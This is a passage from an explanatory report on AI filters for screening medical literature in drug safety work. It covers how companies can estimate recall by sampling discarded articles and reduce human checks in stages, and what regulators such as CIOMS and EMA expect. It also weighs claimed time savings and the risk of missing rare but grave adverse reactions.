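|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 54 | 79% | 51% |
| 660 | 22 | 90% | 47% |
| 1,300 | 10 | 95% | 41% |
| 3,400 | 2 | 99% | 20% |

Without sampling, the filter saves 54% of the reading. Confirming that its recall is 99% would use up more than half of that saving.

A good filter can also fail the check by chance. With only two relevant articles in the discarded pile, a sample of 1,300 would include at least one of them 42% of the time. The company could decide in advance to tolerate one relevant article in the sample, but it would then have to read about 2,000 articles to support 95% recall.

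Pooling samples over time takes much less work. Over ten such collections, the filter would flag 1,980 relevant articles, and a recall of 95% would allow up to 104 misses. Reading about 1,500 discarded articles in total, or 150 per collection, would be enough to support that recall if none were relevant. But the result would be an average, so a filter that had deteriorated only in the latest collection could still pass.

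These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every relevant article in the sample, which is optimistic when such articles are so rare. If the reviewer noticed only 80% of them and found none in a sample of 300, there could still be about 67 misses, and recall could be as low as 75%.

CIOMS also suggests running an independent model alongside the main one. A second model with 97% recall and 97% specificity would flag about 160 of the discarded articles for a person to read. These would probably include both relevant ones if the second model's errors were independent of the filter's. Reading them would be less work than trying to recover missed articles by reading 1,300 at random. The company would still need a random sample to estimate recall, because reading only the flagged articles can't uncover those that both models miss.

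### Reducing human checks in stages

CIOMS recommends that people check a high percentage of the software's decisions at first. As the software performs well on indicators chosen in advance, the company may gradually reduce the frequency, number or depth of the checks. If performance declines, people return to more extensive or full review until it recovers, and the company may have to retrain or retire the model. In CIOMS's example, a program fails to recognise some serious cases, so people review every case it labelled non-serious until they understand the problem.

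For the invented collection, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What people read | Articles read |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel trial | Everything, without seeing the software's decisions | 10,000 |
| Early use | Flagged articles and 1,300 discarded ones | about 5,900 |
| Routine use | Flagged articles and 150 discarded ones | about 4,750 |
| After a decline | Everything, plus articles discarded since the last satisfactory check | more than 10,000 |

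The last stage includes old articles because light sampling detects a decline slowly. If the filter began to miss 20 of the 200 relevant articles in each collection, a sample of 150 discarded articles would have only a 43% chance of including at least one of them. On average, reviewers would need to sample more than two collections to find the first one, and by then the filter would have missed over 40 relevant articles.

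The company also has to decide how many missed articles in a sample should trigger a return to full review. Even if the filter still missed only two articles per collection, a sample of 150 would contain one of them about once in 18 collections. Returning to full review whenever one turns up would be safe but sometimes unnecessary. As a compromise, the company could read a larger sample first.

When a company changes its software, CIOMS advises concentrating the checks on what changed. For example, if the company added a new vaccine to a prompt, reviewers would sample more of the discarded articles about that vaccine.

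Cost savings can tempt a safety department to reduce checks too early. CIOMS warns on its *Working Group XIV* web page that automation focused only on efficiency and financial targets could eliminate the value that people add. A department would have some protection against that pressure if it set the criteria for increasing checks before it reduced them.

### How much error drug safety can tolerate

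Durand (2023), in *Update on AI in pharmacovigilance at EMA*, told companies that mature, high-sensitivity procedures suit automation and "allow for some error tolerance". The slide was about pharmacovigilance in general, although EMA was also experimenting with software to find articles that describe adverse reactions. Some error is presumably tolerable because the same case or safety problem can come to light in several ways, so one missed article rarely matters much.

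Bayer's team took the stricter view that drug safety requires finding every relevant article. The reporting rules are closer to this position, because the 15-day deadline applies to each serious case and neither EMA nor CIOMS exempts articles that software discarded. However, it makes little sense to require perfect recall before software can be used, since human screeners miss articles too. Durand's argument is weakest for the first report of a new reaction, which may not reach the regulator any other way.

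The tolerance also depends on companies making different mistakes, so that one catches what another misses. This becomes less likely as more companies buy the same product. For example, if two companies sell the same medicine and each uses a filter that misses 1% of relevant articles, both will miss a given relevant article once in 10,000 times if the filters' errors are independent, but once in 100 if they use the same filter with the same settings.

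### What an inspector could ask to see

CIOMS lists records that a company should keep, and an inspector could reasonably ask for any of them:

- the risk assessment for the AI system;
- the testing plan, with the acceptance criteria and results;
- the planned safeguards, including the criteria for reducing or increasing human checks;
- the plan for reassessing the risks periodically;
- the plan for continuing the work if the software fails.

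Most of these records describe what the company planned to do. To find out what it did, an inspector could ask the company to trace a published case report, such as the one from Lyon. The company would need to show when its search found the article, what score or answer the software gave, which threshold or prompt was in use that day, and whether a person read the article. If the software discarded the article, the inspector could also ask for the most recent sample of discarded articles, with the reviewers' decisions. A company that kept records only of flagged articles could not answer these questions about a discarded one.

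Companies still set most of the numerical requirements themselves. CIOMS and EMA do not specify a minimum recall, a sample size, or how long a system must perform well before people may check less. One company could therefore set its minimum recall at 99% and another at 85%, and both could have complete records. The CIOMS group avoided detailed rules because it expected them to become outdated quickly.

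A legal minimum for recall would prevent this, but a company could meet it by searching less widely. Suppose that 20 of the 200 relevant articles in the invented collection have uninformative abstracts. The filter finds ten of those and 178 of the other 180, so its recall is 94%. If the company narrows its search to exclude those 20 articles, recall rises to 99%, but the company finds ten fewer relevant articles. A minimum recall would therefore need rules about how widely to search and who labels the test articles. In Europe, the planned revision of GVP Module VI would be a suitable place for these rules.

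## What fewer articles to read means for working hours and patient safety

Once a filter meets its recall target, the company still has to decide whether it is worth running. Suppliers usually cite the share of articles that nobody has to read. The hours saved are harder to establish, because the remaining articles may each take longer to read and the software itself creates work. Any benefit to patients is harder still to establish, because several steps separate a published article from a change to a drug's warnings.

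### Work saved over sampling

Work saved over sampling, on which Biologit's filter scored about 53% in the invented collection, leaves out any saving that a company could get by discarding articles at random:

work saved over sampling = share of articles left unread − (1 − recall)

The subtracted term is the share of articles that reviewers could skip at random and still reach the same recall. Discarding a random fifth of the articles therefore scores 20% − 20%, or zero.

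*Artificial Intelligence Resources for the Screening of Titles and Abstracts* (Barragán, Ortiz Bonett and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 174 studies of such software and found that this was the most common measure of usefulness, although only 28 studies reported it.

In the formula, a percentage point of recall counts the same as a percentage point of reading. In the invented collection, a point of recall is two relevant articles and a point of reading is 100 articles of any kind, so missing one relevant article counts the same as reading 50 extra articles. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, lowering the recall target of Biologit's filter from 99% to 90% would raise its score from 53% to about 76%, although it would miss 20 relevant articles instead of two. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same recall. Many studies fix recall at 95%, which would mean missing ten of the 200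 relevant articles.

At the same recall, a program can save much more work on some collections than on others. Spiero, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies*, simulated the use of ASReview, a free program that reranks the remaining records as a reviewer makes decisions. At 95% recall, it saved 61% to 90% of the work in reviews of treatments but only 32% to 60% in reviews of prognosis. The simulation could stop exactly at 95% because every record was already labeled. A reviewer screening new articles doesn't know when they have reached 95% and would probably read further to be safe.

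### From articles to hours

Suppose that reviewers spend an average of two minutes on each of the 10,000 articles, or 333 hours in all. With Biologit's filter, they have 4,608 articles to read. If these also take two minutes each, reading falls to 154 hours, a saving of 54%. If they take three minutes each, it falls only to 230 hours, a saving of 31%:

saving in reading time = 1 − (share of articles left × new minutes per article ÷ old minutes per article)

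The average reading time per article could rise to three minutes without anyone reading more slowly, because a filter tends to remove the easiest articles, such as laboratory studies that a reviewer can reject from the title. If the 5,392 discarded articles would have taken a little over a minute each, the other 4,608 must already have taken about three minutes each. If the average reached 4.3 minutes, the filter would save no reading time.

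Reading is also only part of the work. Reviewers have to check samples of the discarded articles, and somebody has to test the software, monitor it and keep the records. A filter probably does little to reduce disagreements between reviewers, because the articles they argue about are rarely the ones it discards. An illustrative account for one collection, in hours, might look like this:

| Work | No software | Early use | Routine use |
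|---|---|---|---|
| Reading articles | 333 | 230 | 230 |
| Checking discarded articles (1,300 or 150, at two minutes) | 0 | 43 | 5 |
| Resolving disagreements (100 articles, at ten minutes) | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Validation (a tenth of 500 hours) | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Maintenance and records | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 350 | 350 | 312 |

Reviewers read 54% fewer articles with the filter, but it saves no working hours in early use and 11% in routine use. The 500 hours for validation are based on one person labeling 15,000 articles, enough to include about 299 relevant ones, and on the company spreading the time over ten collections.

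Spreading the work of labelling test articles over 50 collections would raise the routine saving to 22%. Companies that screen a lot of literature should therefore gain more than small ones, even with identical software. If the company tested the software on articles its staff were already screening, as AstraZeneca did, labelling would add little work and the saving would be about 25%.

Checking can use up much of the saving in real projects too. *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis* (Abogunrin, Muir and colleagues, 2025) summarises one small study, which reported that software saved 3.3 hours on 487 records but people then needed two extra hours to cross-check the exclusions and decide on unclear records. Unless the 3.3 hours already allowed for this, the net saving was 1.3 hours. Abogunrin and colleagues also note that two studies found considerable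 savings after counting all the preparation and training time.

### Calculated hours and timed hours

Many published estimates of hours saved multiply the number of unread articles by an assumed reading time per article. Spiero and colleagues report savings of 17.4 to 76.4 hours for reviews of treatments, based on 2,087 to 9,137 unread records at 30 seconds each. They state this assumption openly, but they could not measure the time saved because nobody read those records.

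Rogers, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI to Optimize Maintenance of Health Evidence*, describe software in regular use at McMaster University in Canada, where their team maintains a collection of public health reviews. Over three years, a filter removed 70% of 272,253 references, which the team estimates saved 382 hours. The team assumed, based on 15 years of experience, that staff screen 500 references an hour, or about one every seven seconds. At Spiero and colleagues' 30 seconds per reference, the saving would be about 1,590 hours. At the 60 seconds that Abogunrin and colleagues cite as typical, it would be about 3,180 hours, so a supplier could make the saving look eight times as large by assuming a slower reading speed.

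The estimated saving of 382 hours also leaves out the time spent checking the filter. Between the 2020 searches and October 2024, the McMaster team screened four sets totaling 23,602 references by hand to confirm that the filter still worked. If the filter would have removed 70% of those references, the checks added only about 33 hours of reading, or 9% of the estimated saving, although not all of the checks fell within the three years the estimate covers.

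Time savings are reported less often than workload savings. *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis*, a review based on searches in June 2025, found a median workload saving of 65% from 25 results and a median time saving of 60% from only eight. The two medians are close, but they come from different sets of results, so they don't show that time falls nearly as fast as workload.

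In one of the clearer timed comparisons in Abogunrin and colleagues' review, two teams worked on the same systematic review. The team without automation took 41 hours and 33 minutes, and the team with it took 11 hours and 48 minutes. With only one team on each side, some of the difference may come from the people. In another study, of 75 trials, a tool saved 17% of the time when it assisted reviewers and 45% when it replaced them. A company that has a person review every article can expect a saving closer to 17%.

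### Where "7 to 86 hours" came from

*Cutting Through the Literature Queue*, a post by the drug safety software supplier Clinevotech, claims that AI can reduce the articles needing human review to 23% of those retrieved and save 7 to 86 hours "per review cycle". It attributes both figures to a synthesis published in Frontiers in Pharmacology in January 2025 and presents them as research evidence for AI screening in pharmacovigilance.

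The synthesis is the review by Abogunrin and colleagues, who work for the drug company Roche and the consultancy Cytel. It covers 25 studies of systematic and similar literature reviews, 14 of them found among conference presentations. It does not examine the routine monitoring of literature for side effects. In their discussion section, Abogunrin and colleagues quote both figures from other publications, so neither is a result of the 25 studies.

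The range of 7 to 86 hours comes from a review of software for systematic reviews in cancer research. The 23% comes from *Artificial intelligence in systematic reviews* (2023), which describes a single systematic review whose reviewers stopped after screening 23% of the articles. That paper also mentions a 77% saving in time, but this figure is inferred from the articles left unread, on the assumption that none was relevant. It adds that learning to use the tool takes time.

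The phrase "per review cycle" changes the meaning most. A systematic review answers one question, and reviewers can stop screening when relevant studies seem to have run out. A safety department gets new articles every week and has reporting deadlines to meet. If its cycle is a week, a saving of 86 hours would equal the working time of more than two full-time employees, which nothing in the cited research supports.

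GSK's 97% reduction comes from a drug safety test, but it too is based on comparing machine time with an estimate of human time. No published study appears to have timed a safety department's literature screeners working with and without software.

### The Porto centre's causality tool

Some claims about saving time in pharmacovigilance concern tasks other than literature screening. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance: a narrative review* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the regional pharmacovigilance centre in Porto, Portugal, introduced in 2018. The tool uses a Bayesian network, a model that links the facts of a case by probabilities, to estimate how an expert would rate the likelihood that a medicine caused a reported reaction. According to the abstract, the tool cut processing times from days to hours, but the paper gives no timings to support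 this.

Processing time also differs from working time. If a report waits three days for an expert who needs 20 minutes, a tool that gives an immediate answer cuts three days from the processing time but at most 20 minutes from the expert's work. Staff at Porto also have to enter the details of each case, and they need training to use the interface. The tool may still be valuable because it helps the centre meet deadlines when experts are unavailable. When it rated a link "probable", the experts agreed 87% of the time.

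The tool assesses reports that the centre has already received. It does not search for articles or discard any, so its results can't show how many hours a literature filter would save or how many cases it would miss.

Algarvio and colleagues also cite a study of hospital safety reports in which a deep learning model improved the detection of allergic reactions by 24% and reduced the need for manual review by 64%. This is more promising than a reduction in reading alone, because the model also found more cases. But detecting reactions in hospital reports does not by itself prevent future ones.

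### From an article to a patient

An article found in screening protects patients only if the company files a report or recognises a signal, a regulator judges the evidence strong enough for a new warning, and doctors or patients act on that warning. Most relevant articles don't lead to a new warning, often because they describe reactions already on the label.

EMA's figures cover the middle of this chain. In 2024, according to a summary by Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences (NIHS), EMA reviewed 1,254 potential signals, about 74% of them from the EudraVigilance database. That year, the EU's expert committee on medicine safety assessed 71 signals from EMA and national authorities, and 32 led to changes in product information. For 2025, EMA attributes 27% of its potential signals to literature screening.

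These figures do not show how many changed warnings began with an article. If literature signals advanced at the same rate as the others in 2025, about nine of the 33 signals that EMA sent to the committee came from articles, and about four of those led to a change. This estimate is rough because a published case with a full clinical history may be more convincing than a brief database report, or may repeat what the database already contains.

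The 27% may also understate how much the literature contributes. Published cases enter EudraVigilance as ICSRs, so a signal that EMA credits to the database may rest partly on articles. EMA's literature service supplies less than 1% of these reports, but companies add others from the journals they search themselves. *Impact of literature reports on drug safety signals* notes that many studies have confirmed that literature review is relevant to signal detection.

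Faster screening will rarely bring a warning forward, because the EU committee meets monthly and the reviewer sees the article only a few hours earlier. Missing the article could matter much more, because the company may then have to wait months for another patient to fall ill and another doctor to report the case.

Saved hours could help patients if staff used them to investigate possible signals more thoroughly. Clinevotech points out in its post that the hours can go either to medical analysis or back into the same queue. A department could also cut staff. To find out which happens, a study would have to track how a department used the time, and none appears to have done so.

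### A rare but grave miss

Park and colleagues at AstraZeneca argued that literature screening carries a lower risk because few safety signals come from the literature. EMA's figures only partly support this argument, since literature supplied about a quarter of the agency's potential signals. But those signals came from a very large number of articles, so any particular missed article is unlikely to have contained one. AstraZeneca's share may be lower than EMA's, since a company has trial data and direct reports about its products.

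A low frequency doesn't establish a low risk if the rare event is serious enough. Suppose, as an illustration, that one article in 50,000 contains the first clear evidence of a grave new reaction, and that nine times in ten another source would soon reveal the same problem. The table shows how often screening would lose such an article:

| Share of such articles missed | One lost in every | One lost, with no other source, in every |
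|---|---|---|
| 1% (the filter's average) | 500 collections of 10,000 | 5,000 collections |
| 5% (a human reviewer) | 100 collections | 1,000 collections |
| 20% (the filter, if these articles are unusual) | 25 collections | 250 collections |

If the filter handles these articles as well as any others, AstraZeneca's argument looks sound. A company screening one collection a week would lose an irreplaceable article about once a century, far less often than it would through a human reviewer's lapses. If the filter misses 20% of them because they are unusual, the company would lose one about every five years. Overall recall would barely change, because such articles are so rare.

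*Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance* (Kjoersvik and Bate, 2022) examines whether software is likely to fail in this way. A "black swan" here is a harm that nobody expected, that greatly changes the balance of a medicine's benefits and risks, and that seems predictable afterwards. Machine learning relies on past data, so it might treat the first signs of such a harm as noise. Kjoersvik worked for MSD and Bate for GSK, both drug companies. Their article is an opinion piece about how safety data enter company systems, and it does not test literature screening.

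There is more reason for optimism than the "black swan" label suggests, because a harm that surprises doctors may still be described in terms that software can recognise. Cisapride, a stomach medicine, disturbed the heart's rhythm. Doctors found the link implausible at the time, but the reaction was well known from other drugs. An abstract describing it would have used familiar words, so a filter trained on other medicines would probably have flagged it. With silicone breast implants and suspected autoimmune illness, reports arrived late or not at all, which no filter could have corrected.

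Practolol, a heart drug of the 1970s, is the hardest of their examples. It caused a previously unknown syndrome that included eye and skin damage and scarring inside the abdomen, and the early reports were vague. A classifier trained on typical reactions might well have scored them low.

Published cases did matter for practolol. In 1975 the eye specialist Peter Wright described 27 affected patients in the British Medical Journal, and within about a year the manufacturer had largely withdrawn the drug. His title mentioned "untoward effects" of practolol, so even a simple filter would probably have sent the article to a reviewer. A filter would have been more likely to miss an earlier article about one patient with unexplained dry eyes that mentioned practolol only in a list of medicines. A human screener could easily have missed that too, and Kjoersvik and Bate acknowledge that manual processing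 may not always have helped to identify such events.

Kjoersvik and Bate propose several safeguards. Software should be able to return no prediction and pass the item to a person. Developers should train it with a heavier penalty for missing a rare event. Companies should run two methods that work as differently as possible, and human review should widen when the incoming data changes beyond a set limit.

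These are sensible precautions, but the first depends on how well the software estimates its uncertainty. Bayer's classifier was overconfident, and the translation model that Hakim and colleagues tested tended to give higher confidence to its worse translations. A company could instead exempt new medicines from filtering, which doesn't depend on such estimates. Older medicines can still cause surprises, though usually less often.

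### The missing evidence on patient outcomes

No study appears to have shown that AI screening of the literature speeds up or delays safety signals and warnings, or that it reduces harm to patients. A trial could hardly settle the question, because important signals are so rare that even a large company might wait years for enough of them.

A cheaper approach would be to start from warnings that regulators have already changed. Researchers would identify the earliest articles that supported each change, mix them with the other articles from the same searches, and record which ones the software flagged. EU regulators make about 30 such changes a year, so five years would supply about 150. If the literature contributed to a quarter of those, researchers could test the software on about 37 changes. If it flagged an early article for every one, the result would support a true detection rate of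 at least 90%, by the exact formula used for GSK's test.

Such a test would be harder to run fairly with a large language model. A model trained after a warning became public may already associate the drug with the reaction, and could flag an early, vague article for that reason. Researchers would need to use a model whose training data ended before the warning, or replace the drug's name with an invented one.
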